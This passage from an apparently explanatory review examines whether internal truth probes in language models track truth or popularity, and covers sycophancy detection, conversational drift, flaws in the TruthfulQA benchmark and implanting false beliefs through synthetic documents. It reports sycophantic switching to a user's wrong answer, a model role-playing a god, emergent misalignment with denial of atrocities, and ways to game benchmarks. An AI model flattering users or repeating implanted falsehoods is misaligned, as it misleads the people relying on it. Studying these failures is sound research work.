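- logical, such as a valid inference from two premises
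- fictional, such as "Peter Pan can fly"
- ethical, using acts that most people would recognise as right or wrong.

The researchers used a Google model to generate about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, then removed poor or ambiguous ones by hand. They took the ethical statements from an existing dataset.

Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. A probe trained on definitions, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. This is good evidence of a signal that works across subjects. But the probes also worked on fiction, and a probe that rates a sentence about Peter Pan flying as true is detecting something closer to "correct in this context" than "true of the world". On a disputed subject, a claim can be correct within one community's account of events and still be false.

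Ying and colleagues then studied sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then repeated them with an introduction in which the user claimed to be an expert, such as a mathematician with a doctorate from Berkeley, and favoured one option. The model switched to the user's option in 8.5 percent of cases. The researchers matched each switch with a case in which the same supposed expert favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it.

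Probes trained on the five types were excellent on plain facts but could hardly tell these cases apart, with an AUROC near 0.55. The result was about the same when the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before switching to a wrong answer to agree with the user.

The same probes scored about 0.55 on a set in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted the true statements in this set as lies, because the user expected false ones. A probe that followed only literal truth would have scored near 0, and one that followed the user's expectations would have scored near 1, so the result fits neither.

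Training a probe on all the sets together restored strong performance on every set, including sycophantic answers. So there is a direction that covers all of them, which the narrower probes had not captured. Ying and colleagues also removed the general directions from the activations and found other directions that worked on one subject but were close to chance elsewhere. They conclude that models contain truth directions at every level of generality, from universal to highly specific.

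This does not solve the practical problem, because researchers found the general direction only by including labelled examples of each case. Ying and colleagues themselves warn that new kinds of deception may escape even a broadly trained detector. They can predict how well a probe trained on set A will do on set B from the similarity between the directions *w*_A and *w*_B fitted to each:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

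Here Σ describes how the activations in the test set vary, so the measure ignores differences in directions along which the activations hardly change. It accounts for 98 percent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. But computing it requires *w*_B, which must be fitted on labelled statements from the new subject, so it can't predict how a probe will do on claims that nobody has labelled.

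Post-training, which teaches a model to be helpful and agreeable, seems to make sycophancy harder to detect. When Ying and colleagues trained probes on the four types other than ethics, the probes' AUROC on sycophantic answers was 0.74 in the base version of Llama 3.3 70B's family and 0.62 in the assistant version. In the 8-billion-weight model, it fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Two Qwen models showed a similar fall, but only when the probes were trained with a different setting. Post-training thus appears to move a model's activations for sycophantic answers away from those for other falsehoods.

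Steering a model with the general direction also failed to improve its answers. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one subject raised this ratio by about 5 percent on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. They suggest that the general direction mixes factual content with features related to sycophancy.

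Neither effect is large, and steering made the least difference when the model had initially favoured the wrong answer. But the fourth step of the argument for less caution requires a way to correct falsehoods the model would otherwise repeat.

### Drift within a conversation

These tests all use short prompts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied longer ones in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes-no questions, appended each possible answer, and fitted a probe to the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" in Gemma 3 27B. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and others concerned the topic of a particular conversation.

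They summarised the results with a margin, in which φ is the probe's score, *a*⁺ the factual answer and *a*⁻ the false one:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1 on the question about sound, that question adds 3 to the margin. A negative margin means the probe rates the false answers as more factual.

In a preliminary experiment, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two deliberately wrong answers. Within three exchanges, the margin for unrelated science questions turned negative. The probe may have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data. This forced the probe to find a direction that stayed correct under that instruction.

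Even this sturdier probe reversed during realistic conversations. In one, a model discussed whether it was conscious. In another, a model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. The researchers replayed both scripts to Gemma as if it had written the replies. The margin stayed roughly the same on generic questions but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation.

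The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on general facts was 99 percent with no conversation and 95 percent after either conversation. On questions about chakras, it fell from 78 percent to 0. On questions about consciousness, it fell from 86 to 36 percent, though this is weaker evidence because the "correct" answers are disputable. The chakra result is stronger evidence against the claim that models contain better information than they output, because the internal signal became wrong along with the answers instead of staying correct.

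Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation. When they replayed a debate about consciousness between two models, the representations shifted back and forth with each speaker's turn. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed them very little, presumably because the text was clearly fiction. This suggests that the model's stored knowledge remained intact and that the probe was measuring the position of whichever character the model was playing.

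The evidence covers only a handful of conversations, several of them deliberately strange. Shifts were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and small in the 4-billion-parameter one, so the effect may grow with model size. The only other family tested, Qwen3, reproduced the opposite-day result but answered the subtler questions too poorly for the main experiment. Steering before an answer sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so an intervention tuned on short prompts could backfire later in a long conversation.

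Some claims are probably more prone to drift than others. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how well a claim *P* holds up beside other statements that a model does not reject:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

They estimated each conditional probability by giving the model a sentence of the form "Given *x*, *P*", where *x* is another statement, and applying a probe. The threshold *t* is the lowest score among statements the probe classifies as true. If *P*'s score stays above *t* for 142 of 200 choices of *x*, its stability is 0.71.

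Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. Dies and colleagues then repeatedly challenged the models' claims in conversation. Among claims that a model had rated equally probable, ratings of the less stable ones changed more in 30 of the 36 model-subject combinations. A probe can therefore score a medical claim as highly as a claim about a capital city, even if challenging the model would change the medical claim's score more easily.

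### When would the signal count as a belief?

Reports of truth directions often lead people to say what a model "believes" or "really thinks". Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria that an internal signal should meet before anyone describes it this way, and a signal can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against these criteria, using both whole activations and the outputs of single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

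| Criterion | What it requires | Mendozza and Søgaard's result | Can researchers test it on a disputed claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The signal is right where the model should have the answer | Strong in large models | Only with agreed labels |
| Coherence | Scores fit together across negations, paraphrases and combinations | Moderate | Yes |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the signal works across subjects | Achieved by training on diverse data | Only with agreed labels |
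| Use | The model relies on the signal when producing text | Steering reliably changed behaviour | Yes, by steering |

These results are fairly encouraging. The result on uniformity agrees with Ying and colleagues' finding that diverse training data recovers a general direction. The result on use seems to conflict with their steering experiment, but a direction can reliably change a model's behaviour without making its answers more accurate.

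Accuracy tests need agreed labels, so Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and most claims about the future. On the remaining claims, properties other than truth will also match the labels, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by the scientific community. Uniformity is supposed to justify extending the results to subjects without labels, because a signal that works the same way everywhere could be read there too, but researchers can confirm uniformity only on subjects with labels.

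Scores can be tested for coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the scores for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Dies and colleagues instead tested whether the scores for two statements and for the "Given *x*, *P*" sentence joining them could all come from one set of probabilities, and found that the scores generally needed only small adjustments to fit. However, coherence is a weak test of whether a direction tracks truth, because a direction that tracked what most Westerners believe would also largely pass.

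The four criteria apply to a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a belief must also persist through a conversation. If it must, the signal in the chakra conversation would not qualify as a belief.

### From encyclopedic facts to a heated exchange

Suppose a parent who says she is a nurse has argued for ten messages that a vaccine caused her son's autism, and the assistant finally writes that she is probably right. The developer runs a probe trained on statements about cities and chemical elements, and it classifies the reply as true. This result is little evidence that the vaccine claim is true. The probe may be unable to detect sycophancy, or the conversation may have shifted the model's representations along with its answer. If the assistant had instead written that vaccines do not cause autism, a probe trained on a badly chosen layer might have classified that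 reply as false.

Testing the claim outside the conversation is more promising. The developer could give the model "Vaccines cause autism" and its negation in separate, empty prompts, and read both at a middle layer with a probe trained on varied data. The nurse's credentials and the earlier messages could not then affect the scores, and if the two scores did not point in opposite directions, the developer would know the reading was faulty. If the isolated claim scored as false while the assistant was agreeing with it in the conversation, the developer would have reason to suspect that the assistant had given in.

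Scoring a claim in isolation works only if the claim makes sense alone. Judging whether the vaccine harmed this particular child requires details from the conversation, and judging a claim about yesterday's news requires documents in the prompt. The isolated score also depends on a probe trained on uncontroversial facts working on a disputed one, which the five-type experiment did not test. Researchers could add sycophantic answers to a probe's training data because they could see when the model had abandoned its original answer. They could also add the vaccine claim, using the medical evidence to label it, but they can't label a claim as true or false while the question is unsettled.

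## How often do models repeat popular falsehoods, and how well is this measured?

People who argue for less caution point to models whose answers repeat popular falsehoods even though their activations separate true claims from false ones. How much this matters depends partly on how often the answers are wrong. The standard test, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), has 817 short questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that cold weather tells us global warming is a hoax.

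Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the text the model learned from. They contrast it with errors like GPT-3's answer to 1,241 × 123, which was 14,812 instead of 152,643. GPT-3 got the multiplication wrong because it had learned too little from its training text, but it missed the heart attack question because it had learned that text well, including people's false beliefs. More training of the same kind should reduce the arithmetic errors, but it could make imitative falsehoods more common.

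Lin and colleagues tried their early questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. A score on this set measures how well a model answers questions chosen to be difficult. It doesn't measure how often ordinary users get false answers, and the researchers warn that it could be too high or too low for a deployed system. The set also leaves out long conversations. Audits that test real chatbots on current news falsehoods come closer to everyday use.

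### Truthful answers and informative answers

In TruthfulQA, an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would therefore score perfectly for truthfulness. For this reason, Lin and colleagues also judged whether each answer was informative, meaning it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. Their human baseline was one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes per question.

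| Who answered | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |
| GPT-3 with its best prompt | 58% | 21% | 42% |

With its best prompt, which encouraged it to be truthful, GPT-3 gave true answers 58 percent of the time, but only 21 percent of its answers were both true and informative. The remaining 37 percent were true but told the user little or nothing. Changing the prompt had a large effect on the share of true answers but not on the share that were both true and informative, so encouraging GPT-3 to be truthful made it more evasive. A high truthfulness score can't be used to argue for or against abstention unless informative answers are counted separately.

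Two outside checkers disagreed with 6 to 7 percent of the reference answers, although Lin and colleagues suspect that the checkers were wrong in some of these cases. Differences between models that score well above 90 percent may therefore mean little.

### Why larger models did worse in 2021

In 2021 tests, the largest model in a family was generally the least truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, an open variant of GPT-3, was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

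As the mirror example suggests, small models could score well by saying nothing useful. Lin and colleagues checked this with a version in which the model doesn't write an answer at all. They took the true reference answers *T* and the false ones *F* for a question *q*, measured the probability the model gave to each, and calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{a \in T} P(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a \in T} P(a \mid q) + \sum_{a \in F} P(a \mid q)}$$

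If a model gives the true answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 and the false ones 0.05 and 0.02, its score is the true answers' share of the total probability, 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. A model can't raise this score by evading the question, but larger models still did worse than smaller ones, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

Odd wording could also have confused the larger models. To test this, the researchers changed one to three words in each question, which kept its form but turned it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these questions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores, so most of the errors probably came from the misconceptions themselves.

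This pattern has since disappeared. By January 2025, the highest-scoring models were often the most capable, and even base models seemed to improve with size, according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Base models still scored well below assistants of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training is now a major reason assistants avoid repeating myths.

### How to pass without seeing the question

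Many researchers use a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA because it is easy to grade. Each question has one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones. Lin and colleagues originally scored models on the probability they gave each answer separately, but later evaluations commonly showed a model all the options and had it pick one, which lets it compare them.

Suppose a question about cracking your knuckles has the options "you will get arthritis", "your joints will become arthritic", "you will develop arthritis in your hands" and "nothing in particular happens". The first three make almost the same claim and only one answer can be right, so even a test-taker who had never heard of arthritis could work out that the fourth is the best guess. Incorrect options often resemble each other in this way because Lin and colleagues included many paraphrases to help with grading written answers.

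Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules of this kind could reach 79.6 percent accuracy with the question hidden. Turner's implementation got about two thirds of the answers right, compared with 22 percent for guessing.

Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) replied with a two-choice version, which pairs the correct answer with one stating the popular misconception, so there is no odd one out. Models performed very similarly on both versions, and they concluded that earlier results were probably valid. Nearly all models did better with two options than with five or six, which they take as a sign that the extra options gave no help. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because guessing alone is right half the time with two options and about a fifth of the time with five.

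### Scores in 2025 and 2026

GPT-3's 58 percent is weak evidence of how current assistants perform. Evans and colleagues judged that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on the two-choice version, although they had no human baseline for that version. The other models they tested, including all the open ones, had room for improvement.

The scores published for 2026 are hard to compare. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) cites a public leaderboard on which the top score in May 2026 was 66.9 percent, for Granite 3.3 8B Instruct. In the same month, Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, listed 81.9 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, 79.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 73.4 for the smaller Qwen3-32B on its page *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA (Score)*. The page doesn't specify the test version or scoring method. The first leaderboard must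 be missing much stronger models, since an 8-billion-parameter model tops it, and Wizwand's list also lacks closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Current models clearly do better than GPT-3, but these lists don't show how often the best ones still repeat popular falsehoods.

A model can score badly just because it answers in the wrong format. *TriEval* (2026) gave four models 30 questions and told them to answer with a single letter. Claude Haiku scored 0 percent because it wrote explanations instead of letters, while the other three scored between 40 and 83 percent. The questions that all the models most often got wrong concerned deeply embedded cultural myths.

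TruthfulQA's questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them. Evans and colleagues add that developers may use the benchmark, or questions inspired by it, as a target in post-training. A model could then correctly answer questions about breaking mirrors and cracking knuckles without being any more reliable on newer myths.

### Six surface features

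The two-choice version removed the odd-one-out trick, but Namjoo and colleagues found another. They took its 790 question pairs, threw away the questions and described each of the 1,580 answers with six numbers:

- how many negation words it contains, such as "no" or "not"
- whether it opens with a negation
- the share of hedging words, such as "probably"
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
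- how varied its vocabulary is.

They trained a logistic regression on these six numbers, none of which contains information about mirrors, vaccines or the climate, and tested it on pairs it had not seen. It classified 68.9 percent of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. This is slightly above the leaderboard's top score of 66.9 percent, although Namjoo and colleagues point out that the two figures measure different things.

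Most of the predictive power came from the two negation features, without which the AUROC fell to 0.592. The word "no" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, so about 80 percent of the answers containing it are correct. "Nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no incorrect ones.

Namjoo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a small language model, fine-tuned on the answer options alone, reached 83 percent on the two-choice version. Part of that score probably reflects knowledge, because a model can recognise "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" as a myth without seeing the question. The score is therefore weaker evidence against the test than the result from the six features, which such knowledge cannot explain.

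To clean the benchmark, Namjoo and colleagues gave each pair *i* a score for how strongly it reinforces the pattern:

$$b_i = \sum_{f} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\cdot\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

Here β is the weight the classifier gives to feature *f*, and Δz is how far the correct answer exceeds the incorrect one on that feature, in standard deviations. The bar marks the average difference across all pairs. The last factor is 1 if the pair's difference has the same sign as the average and 0 otherwise. Suppose correct answers contain more negations and more words on average, and the weights are 0.8 for negation and 0.2 for length. If a pair's correct answer is 1.5 standard deviations higher than its incorrect one on negation but 0.5 lower on length, the pair's score is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Length adds nothing because the correct answer is shorter in this pair but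 longer on average.

The procedure removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUROC is no higher than 0.53. It then puts back any pair that doesn't push the AUROC above that limit. This left 476 pairs, on which the six features predicted the correct answer only 52.2 percent of the time. Fourteen open models ranked in much the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one (rank correlation 0.915), so the shortcut probably hadn't distorted comparisons between those models much.

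Correct answers about misconceptions naturally contain many negations, because people use them to deny myths. Namjoo and colleagues accept this and advise caution in interpreting the role of negation. Their cleaning also tends to remove direct denials of simple myths. It kept 31 of the 55 pairs on health, 3 of the 16 on nutrition, and only 1 of the 10 on politics, so the cleaned version is almost useless for testing political claims.

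The reply explains the imbalance, but the imbalance can still cause problems. An assistant that had learned to contradict whatever it was asked would do well on TruthfulQA, and would then wrongly deny claims that sound strange but are true. Classifiers trained on the benchmark can learn the same habit, so truth probes trained on it may too. Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new pairs of answers in which the false answer had the negations and hedges and the true one was a plain assertion. A classifier using activations from Llama 3.2 3B picked the true answer in only 27 percent of these pairs when trained on the full benchmark, and in 45 percent when trained on the cleaned version.

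### What sounds true and what is true

A better-balanced test would mix familiar false claims with strange true ones. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, collected 277 common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles", and 287 surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Before each test claim, they showed the model a series of obvious statements with correct labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled false. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False" as the next answer.

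Every claim that sounds true in the labelled examples is true, so a model could continue by labelling either what is true or what sounds true. Only the test claims distinguish these two rules. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, because it may have labelled the claim by how true it sounds.

Wen and colleagues ran this test at many points in the training of OLMo 3 and Apertus, two families of open models whose developers released intermediate versions. The models switched back and forth between relying on plausibility and relying on truth, sometimes from one saved version to the next, rather than shifting once from plausibility to truth. The same happened in the researchers' other tests, including one where the answers to a series of sums ran 1, 2, 3 and the next sum broke the pattern. After more than 2 trillion tokens of training, OLMo 3 32B's accuracy on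 that test went from 81 percent to 0 and back to 81.7 percent within about 40 billion tokens.

Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets, including general-knowledge questions, stayed stable throughout, so the models had not simply forgotten what they had learned. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for limited space in the model, and that the most recent training text may determine which one the model uses. This remains a hypothesis, though they could shift the arithmetic result in either direction by choosing the training text.

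All these versions were base models, and post-training could make one of the two rules dominate. The switching still complicates any policy based on testing. If a developer finds that one version of a model follows truth when it conflicts with plausibility, the next version may not, even if it scores the same on standard benchmarks.

### Do models just pick the more famous name?

A simple explanation for many false answers is that models choose whatever appeared most often in training. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, developed a formal version of this idea. Suppose a question activates one association that leads to the right answer and another that leads to the wrong one. Under their assumptions,

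$$\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_{\text{wrong}}}{\pi_{\text{right}}} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{wrong}}}{c_{\text{right}}}$$

where π is how common each association is in the training text and *c* is how strongly it leads to its answer. If the two are equally strong and the wrong one is ten times as common, the wrong answer is roughly ten times as likely. The main assumption is that the rest of the question doesn't shift the balance between the two associations, which will often be untrue.

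Hu and colleagues tested models on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes someone in terms that fit both candidates, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, one question describes a theoretical physicist who was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, with Edward Witten and Albert Einstein as the options. Without web search, error rates ranged from 2.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in between. Gemini's error rate may be misleadingly low because Hu and colleagues used Gemini to write the questions.

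If the models simply preferred famous names, their errors should be concentrated where the wrong candidate is the more famous one. Hu and colleagues measured fame by the length of a scientist's Wikipedia page, its views and its external links. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.3 percent of the questions but in only 44.6 to 57.1 percent of the errors, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Every model did better when the wrong candidate was the more famous:

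| Model and setting | Error rate, wrong candidate more famous | Error rate, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |

This makes sense if models have learned more about famous people, including which prizes they won. A model would then find it easier to rule out Einstein as someone who never won a Nobel Prize than to rule out an obscure chemist.

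Missing knowledge explains only some of the errors. Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact directly, in a separate question for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low reasoning answered both correctly in 61 percent of the cases where it had chosen the wrong scientist. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors. Models can therefore state a fact correctly when asked for it but fail to apply it in a comparison, which supports the idea that answers can be less accurate than the information a model holds.

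Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from associations between particular people and particular awards, institutions or fields. They could not check this against the training text, which the developers keep private. The fame result also does not show whether models favour popular claims, because people may often repeat both a myth about a famous subject and its correction.

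## Does the internal signal separate what is true from what is widely said?

The second step of the argument for less caution is that a model's truth signal is separate from the popularity of a claim. Most tests of truth probes can't check this, because nearly all the true statements in them are also the popular ones. Suppose a test contains 100 statements, divided like this:

| | Popular | Unpopular |
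|---|---|---|
| True | 45 | 5 |
| False | 5 | 45 |

A detector that measured only popularity would classify the 50 popular statements as true and the 50 unpopular ones as false. It would be right about 90 of the 100 and have an AUROC of 0.90 (counting ties as half), but it would misclassify all five unpopular truths and all five popular falsehoods.

A detector that measures truth but makes random mistakes on a tenth of the statements also scores 90 percent overall, but it gets about nine of the ten popular falsehoods and unpopular truths right. Only the results on those ten statements can distinguish the two detectors. Such statements also matter most on contested topics, since a successful disinformation campaign produces popular falsehoods.

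The ten statements are good for testing a probe, but a probe trained only on them could learn that popular claims are false. It would then score 100 percent on new statements of the same kind and 0 percent on ordinary ones. A high score on popular falsehoods is therefore good evidence of a truth signal only if the probe learned from other material or also works on ordinary claims.

Marks and Tegmark showed that the signal reflects more than how likely a text is, but they used uncontroversial statements, so their results could not show whether it tracks truth or common belief. Negating such statements doesn't help, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France also believes that it isn't in Japan.

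### Probes and popular misconceptions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the signal in 11 open models using TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers are common misconceptions. They gave each model questions followed by either a correct or an incorrect answer, saved the activations at the last token and trained a linear probe on them. No question appeared in both the training and the test data. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, to 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B.

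They compared the probe with three measures based on the model's output, using four of the models. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. They also ran CCS, which reads activations but needs no labels.

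| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | CCS | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The gap disappeared on three sets of ordinary questions covering science, common sense and fact-checking, where P(True) for Qwen2 7B had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 and a detector based on its activations had 0.91 to 0.97. Cho and colleagues explain that a model confidently asserts the wrong answer to a misconception question, so measures based on its output reflect that confidence instead of correctness. This is the pattern to expect if the output follows popular opinion and the activations contain something more accurate.

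But the comparison is uneven, because the probe learned from hundreds of labelled misconceptions while the output measures had no labels. Like a probe trained on the ten unusual statements in the example, this one could have scored well by learning to label popular claims false.

A probe trained on TruthfulQA should also do well on ordinary questions if it has learned truth, but worse than chance if it has learned "popular means false". Across the eight models tested, the probes' average AUROC on the three ordinary sets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Only Mistral 7B was clearly below chance, and four others were near chance, at 0.50 to 0.54. These probes seem to have learned mostly something specific to TruthfulQA.

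CCS is harder to dismiss because it scored 0.80 and 0.85 on the two larger models without being shown which answers were correct. But it finds any property that reliably differs between the two answers to a question, and in TruthfulQA, popularity and negation are both likely to differ this way.

Cho and colleagues improved transfer to a new dataset by training on several others at once. The average AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five larger models, so those models have a direction that works across several kinds of question. But these averages cover transfer to the three ordinary datasets, on which a popularity detector would also do well. Training on ordinary questions and testing on misconceptions is a more useful way to find out whether the signal separates what is true from what is widely said.

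### Why GPT-2's score is a warning

GPT-2's AUROC of 0.80 on TruthfulQA is suspicious because the model holds very few facts by current standards. Joint training barely helped the three GPT-2 models, which stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 on the ordinary sets. A probe can therefore score well on TruthfulQA in a model with almost no truth signal that works on other datasets. It isn't clear whether size is the reason, since the models with fewer than a billion weights were also the only ones without post-training.

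Wording explains much of GPT-2's result. The six surface features that Namjoo and colleagues counted reach 0.715 without any language model. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar score, 0.731, for a logistic regression and attributes it to style, because the true answers tend to be longer and more hedged.

Cho and colleagues did control for some of these cues:

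- **Length.** A probe that used only length had an AUROC of 0.54, and balancing the lengths of the answers cost the main probe about 1 percent.
- **Simple properties of the activations**, such as their overall size. These correlated only weakly with the probe's scores.
- **Exact wording.** They wrote five paraphrases of each answer, and a probe tested on paraphrases it had not seen reached 0.926.

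They acknowledge as a limitation that they did not control for negation, which was by far the most informative of Namjoo and colleagues' six features. The paraphrases remove neither negation nor popularity, because a reworded denial is usually still a denial and a reworded myth is as popular as the original.

Namjoo and colleagues' reversed pairs, in which the false answers contain the denials, show how much this could matter. They trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, each using a different model's activations, and five did worse than chance on these pairs. The least accurate used Llama 3.2 3B, the model with the highest AUROC in Cho and colleagues' study. But Namjoo and colleagues averaged the final layer's activations over all the tokens, while Cho and colleagues used the last token in a middle layer, where the truth signal is usually stronger.

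The same problem affects another of the datasets. Cho and colleagues report that a probe trained and tested on HaluEval, a set of accurate and invented answers, reached 0.99, which they take to indicate a correctness signal. But Namjoo and colleagues' six features reach 0.973 on HaluEval's question-answering set. The invented answers in that set average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so most of the 0.99 could come from length.

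Steering gives some evidence that the direction does more than reflect wording. Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2 7B on questions the probe was not trained on. Adding the direction lowered the model's error rate from 56 to 52 percent, and subtracting the direction raised it from 56 to 61 percent. Random directions had almost no effect. So the model uses the direction, but a direction that only made it more likely to deny claims would also reduce errors on TruthfulQA, where denials are usually correct.

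The larger models' AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97 is too high for six surface features to explain, so these models probably represent something about the content of misconceptions. They might represent whether a claim is true, or they might represent whether it is a well-known myth. Many texts describe the seven years of bad luck after breaking a mirror as a superstition, so a model could learn to recognise it as one. Recognising known myths would help with the vaccine question, which doctors have answered in public many times, but not with a falsehood that spread last month and that few people have rebutted.

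### Beliefs of past eras

Researchers can also fit a direction to opinion and compare it with the truth direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* did this with historical beliefs. The study used 15 characters, ten of them historical figures such as Charles Darwin and five of them typical people of a period. For each character, it had 120 false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on the same topics the character would have rejected. Since all these statements are false, a probe that separates the two groups must be using something other than truth.

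The cosine between this probe's direction and the truth direction was −0.003, which means they were almost at right angles (a cosine of 1 would mean they were the same). The model therefore seems to represent what people once believed separately from what is true.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Activations contain thousands of numbers, and almost any two unrelated directions in a space that large are nearly at right angles. With 8,192 numbers, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.01. The historical beliefs are also no longer popular. Most modern writers who mention the aether do so to explain that it doesn't exist, so a detector of present-day popularity could score these claims as low as a truth detector would.

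The same study tested whether the truth signal changes when a model plays one of these characters. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each character's voice, and it then identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the training raised the probe's scores by only 0.05 for statements the character would have believed. When challenged, the model defended these claims just 14 percent of the time. So a model can fluently repeat a false belief while its truth signal hardly changes, which supports the idea that the signal is separate from the output.

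After this training, though, the false beliefs scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for claims that were true and accepted at the time. If training added only 0.05, the false beliefs would have started near 0.38, more than a third of the way from the average falsehood to the average truth. According to the study, these falsehoods sound plausible, and the probe may respond to a different property when applied to them. Sounding plausible seems to raise a false claim's score.

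The signal moved much further in a model with emergent misalignment, which occurs when training on narrow harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. In this version of Llama 3.3 70B, false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them rose by 0.28 on the scale, and the model defended its false claims 56 percent of the time. The bad medical advice didn't change the historical facts or make denying them more common, so neither truth nor popularity explains the shift. This suggests that the probe was following something like the model's own belief.

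### Training models on false documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, deliberately changed the popularity of claims. For each of 24 false claims, they used a language model to write tens of thousands of documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks, that treated the claim as fact. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time, using 40,000 of its documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

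After the training, a standard truth probe fitted to 200 general-knowledge statements classified the false version of most of the claims as true and the original fact as false. The main exceptions were the most obvious falsehoods.

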